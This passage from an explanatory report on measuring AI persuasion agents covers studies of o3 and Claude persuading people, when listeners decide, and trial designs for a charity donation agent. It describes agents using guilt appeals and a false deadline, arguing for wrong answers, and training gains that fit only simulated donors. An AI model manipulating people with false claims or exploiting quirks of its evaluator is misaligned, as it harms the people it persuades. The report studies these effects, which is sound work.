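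In half of the games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest it had to ask or infer. The target was a program that followed strict rules, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own views. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | o3, values hidden | o3, values shown | Human persuaders, values hidden | Human persuaders, values shown |
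|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When o3 couldn't see what a human target knew and valued, it rarely asked. It averaged 0.4 such questions per game with people playing a role and 0.6 with people who had their own views, compared with 4.7 with the program. It revealed about five facts per game to people who had their own views, whether or not it could see their values. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuaded people without working out what they thought, perhaps through rhetoric and a large amount of information. If so, a fixed message with the same facts might do nearly as well.

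When o3 could see what people valued, though, it succeeded far more often with those who had their own views. That comparison rests on 41 games, and the difference is no longer significant when the researchers include games they had excluded because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values. Still, an agent that starts with information about its targets may gain a lot from adapting to them.

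OpenAI also hadn't trained o3 for this game. An agent rewarded for persuading has more reason to learn to ask questions. The persuader trained in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* usually opened with a question, although its instructions and reward encouraged that.

An agent can also learn to adapt in ways that people don't require. The program never gave information unless asked, so an agent trained on it would have to learn to ask good questions. People, however, often mention what they care about without being asked. When role-playing people's values were hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of them, though only 2% of those conversations would have succeeded under the program's rules.

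### Timing within a conversation

Simulated listeners may also make up their minds at different moments from people. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) studied this in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. They trained a probe on simulated conversations to predict whether the listener had been persuaded, then applied it after every turn of other conversations.

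In the PersuasionForGood conversations, which have about 20 turns, the probe predicted donations best after turns 8, 10 and 12, when people typically said whether they would give. Later turns, full of payment details and goodbyes, made the predictions worse. In a set of conversations between language models, usually about 10 turns long, the predictions were poor until the last one or two turns and then became almost perfect. The simulated listeners typically stayed sceptical until the end and then decided.

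An agent trained on such listeners could learn to keep arguing and save its best tactic for last. People might decide before they heard that tactic. The charity's false deadline could then fail because it came too late, not because people ignore deadlines.

The probe shows when a decision becomes visible in the text, not when a tactic would have the most effect. Someone may decide several turns before saying so. Besides having different speakers, the two sets of conversations differ in content, since the human ones begin with small talk and all concern one charity. Jaipersaud and colleagues also had a language model create more failed conversations, because most of the originals were successful. To measure the effect of timing, the charity would have to place the same sentence at an early, middle or late turn, chosen at random.

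In both of the study's sets, persuaders used more emotional appeals with listeners whom the probes rated as extraverted. Jaipersaud and colleagues suggest that extraverts may be more open to such appeals. But extraversion was correlated with how often persuaders used them, not with how well the appeals worked, so persuaders may simply have written more emotionally to chattier people.

### Tactics that wear off

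An isolated test measures a person's first encounter with a tactic, so it can overestimate the tactic's effect as well as underestimate it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. For each question, a computer randomly chose whether the partner argued for the right or the wrong answer.

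Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about 1 point with each question, while the humans' rate stayed level. By the tenth question, its lead would have been about 4 points. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the earlier human persuaders and lost 0.8 points per question.

Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where its success fell by 1.6 points per question. The decline on other questions was small and not significant. After people had stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu, Salvi and colleagues think people learned to discount a partner they had caught being unreliable. The researchers didn't randomise who caught Claude, so some of the gap may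 reflect people who were harder to persuade from the start, but there was no such gap with human persuaders.

The decline occurred over ten short chats, not within one conversation, so it matters most to a charity whose agent contacts the same donors every month. The false deadline might raise donations in a single test, but donors who notice the next day that the appeal is still open might trust every later message less.

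### Experiments that keep more of the conversation

The charity can recover part of what it loses by adding groups to its experiment, such as a yoked group, whose members receive what the agent chose for somebody else. The table shows the result each comparison would give in the invented case of the three objections.

| Comparison | Difference in donation rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt for everyone, against no tactics | 0 points | Guilt's average effect when nothing guides its use |
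| Whole agent, against the agent with all tactics forbidden | +20 points | Everything the agent achieves with its tactics |
| Whole agent, against the agent with guilt forbidden | +7 points | What guilt adds to this agent, given what it does instead |
| Whole agent, against the yoked group | +20 points | The fit between the tactics and the donor |
| Yoked group, against no tactics | 0 points | The agent's mix and order of tactics without that fit |

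Testing the whole agent alongside the individual tactics shows how much of its effect the tactics don't explain. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, point out that random assignment is enough to measure the effect of a whole policy, as long as the policy stays the same. If the agent learns from early participants, later ones talk to a different agent, so the charity should stop all learning during the experiment.

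**The agent with one tactic forbidden.** This test repeats with people the bans that the charity ran in simulation. In the example, an agent forbidden to use guilt uses no tactic on donors who feel no responsibility, so 40% of them give instead of 60%, and the overall rate falls from 60% to 53%. If it used the deadline on them instead, only 30% of them would give, and guilt would appear to be worth 10 points rather than 7. To learn whether guilt works on everyone or only on the donors the agent picks, the charity also needs the result for guilt given to everyone.

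Each member of the yoked group is paired with someone who talked to the agent and receives the same sequence of messages. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) uses yoking to study how people solve mazes. Some participants planned a route, while others saw the same mazes but only had to watch for a red dot. Comparing the two groups' answers to later questions separates the effect of planning from the effect of seeing the maze.

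Yoking suits agents that act without words. In the two-square task of Dezfouli and colleagues, a new participant could get the rewards that the adversary had laid out for someone else. Both would face the same 25 rewards in each square, so the difference in their choices would show how much of the adversary's influence came from reacting to the player.

Messages copied from one donor's conversation into another's soon stop making sense. A donor who never mentioned money would read "I understand that things are tight", and the comparison would measure the effect of confusion as well as the effect of messages not being tailored to the donor. The charity could instead copy only the sequence of tactics and have a language model write a sensible reply using the assigned tactic at each turn. The conversation would stay coherent, but the model would still adapt its wording to the donor, so the comparison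 would measure only the value of tailoring the choice of tactic.

The charity can also write down when the agent appears to use each tactic and test that as a rule for choosing tactics. In the shared-pool game, a simple formula similarly came close to the trained manager. Here, a three-line rule matching tactics to objections would reach 60% without the agent.

### Drawing the next tactic at random

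Researchers can also randomise repeatedly within one conversation. Health researchers use a similar design, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises each patient's treatment at several points and can base the options on how the patient has responded. *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials (SMARTs)* (2024) describes a SMART for cancer pain in which patients first received either one or five sessions of training in coping with pain. A second randomisation then decided their next treatment, with separate options for those who had responded and those who hadn't.

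The trial contains eight strategies because each of two first treatments can be combined with either of two follow-ups for people who respond and either of two for people who don't. One strategy is to give five sessions, then stop if the patient responds and repeat the training if not. According to *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs* (2022), this design lets researchers estimate the effects of such strategies without bias.

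Fresh and Shin propose a similar experiment for conversations but don't run it. At chosen turns, a computer would draw the next message at random, given what had been said so far. For the charity, it could draw a guilt appeal, the matching offer, the deadline or no tactic at each of five turns. With 1,600 people, about 400 would get the guilt appeal at the third turn and about 400 would get no tactic. Hesitant donors would be no more likely than others to get the guilt appeal, so the comparison would avoid the reverse causation in ordinary transcripts. Grouping donors by what they had just written would show the effects of +20, −10 and −10 points that cancel out in the average.

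The result is guilt's effect at that turn when the tactics at the other turns are random, but the agent doesn't use guilt that way. The charity can also use the same data to estimate how well the agent's own choices would do. It runs the agent on each saved conversation to see which tactic the agent would have picked, and keeps only the people who happened to receive that tactic. With one turn and four equally likely options, a quarter of the 1,600 people match, and in the example 60% of those 400 give.

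The number of people who match a given sequence shrinks quickly as conversations get longer. With two turns, there are 16 possible sequences and about 100 people match each one. With five turns, there are 1,024 and one or two people match each. *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2026) gives this rapid growth in sequences as the reason most existing SMARTs have only two stages.

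Randomising a message doesn't keep its meaning constant, either. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot's expression of understanding for someone's concern seems sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies. They suggest grouping conversations by features such as tone and estimating the effect in each group. The charity would have to choose those features, and it could again miss the one its agent responds to.

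### When a null result counts against the simulator

If the deadline sentence has no effect on people, the charity can fairly test its simulated donors by giving them exactly what the people received. If the sentence then raises donations by 8 points among simulated donors and by 1 point among people, with a margin of error of 5 points, the simulator is wrong about that sentence. Lost context can't explain the difference, because the simulated donors didn't have the context either. If the simulator had predicted a rise of 5 points, the result from people would not be precise enough to contradict it.

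Comparing the experiment with the simulated evidence is unfair if that evidence comes from banning the deadline in whole conversations. The ban measured what the deadline adds when the agent chooses the donor and the moment, while the experiment measured its effect on people picked at random. Only a ban tested in conversations with people can contradict the simulated result. A null result in the experiment may even support the simulator, since accurate simulated donors with the three objections would also show no average effect.

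A simulator can also predict correctly how each kind of donor behaves but get the share of each kind wrong. If 60% of the simulated donors said "I'll do it another day" and 20% raised each of the other two objections, the deadline would raise their donations by 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points on average. Real donors raise the three objections equally often, so the deadline would have no average effect on them. The charity could detect this error by comparing people and simulated donors who raised the same objection, and correct it by changing the mix of simulated donors.

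If the whole agent has no effect on people either, and the experiment is large enough to rule out the gain seen in simulation, the training gain was probably specific to the simulator. If the agent raises donations but no single tactic does, the agent learned something that works on people. The yoked group, whose members received another donor's messages word for word, helps to show what that is. If this group also gives more than the control group, either the coders missed a tactic or the agent's usual order works on almost anyone. If it doesn't, the agent's advantage probably comes from responding to the donor, although the mismatched messages may also have put people off.
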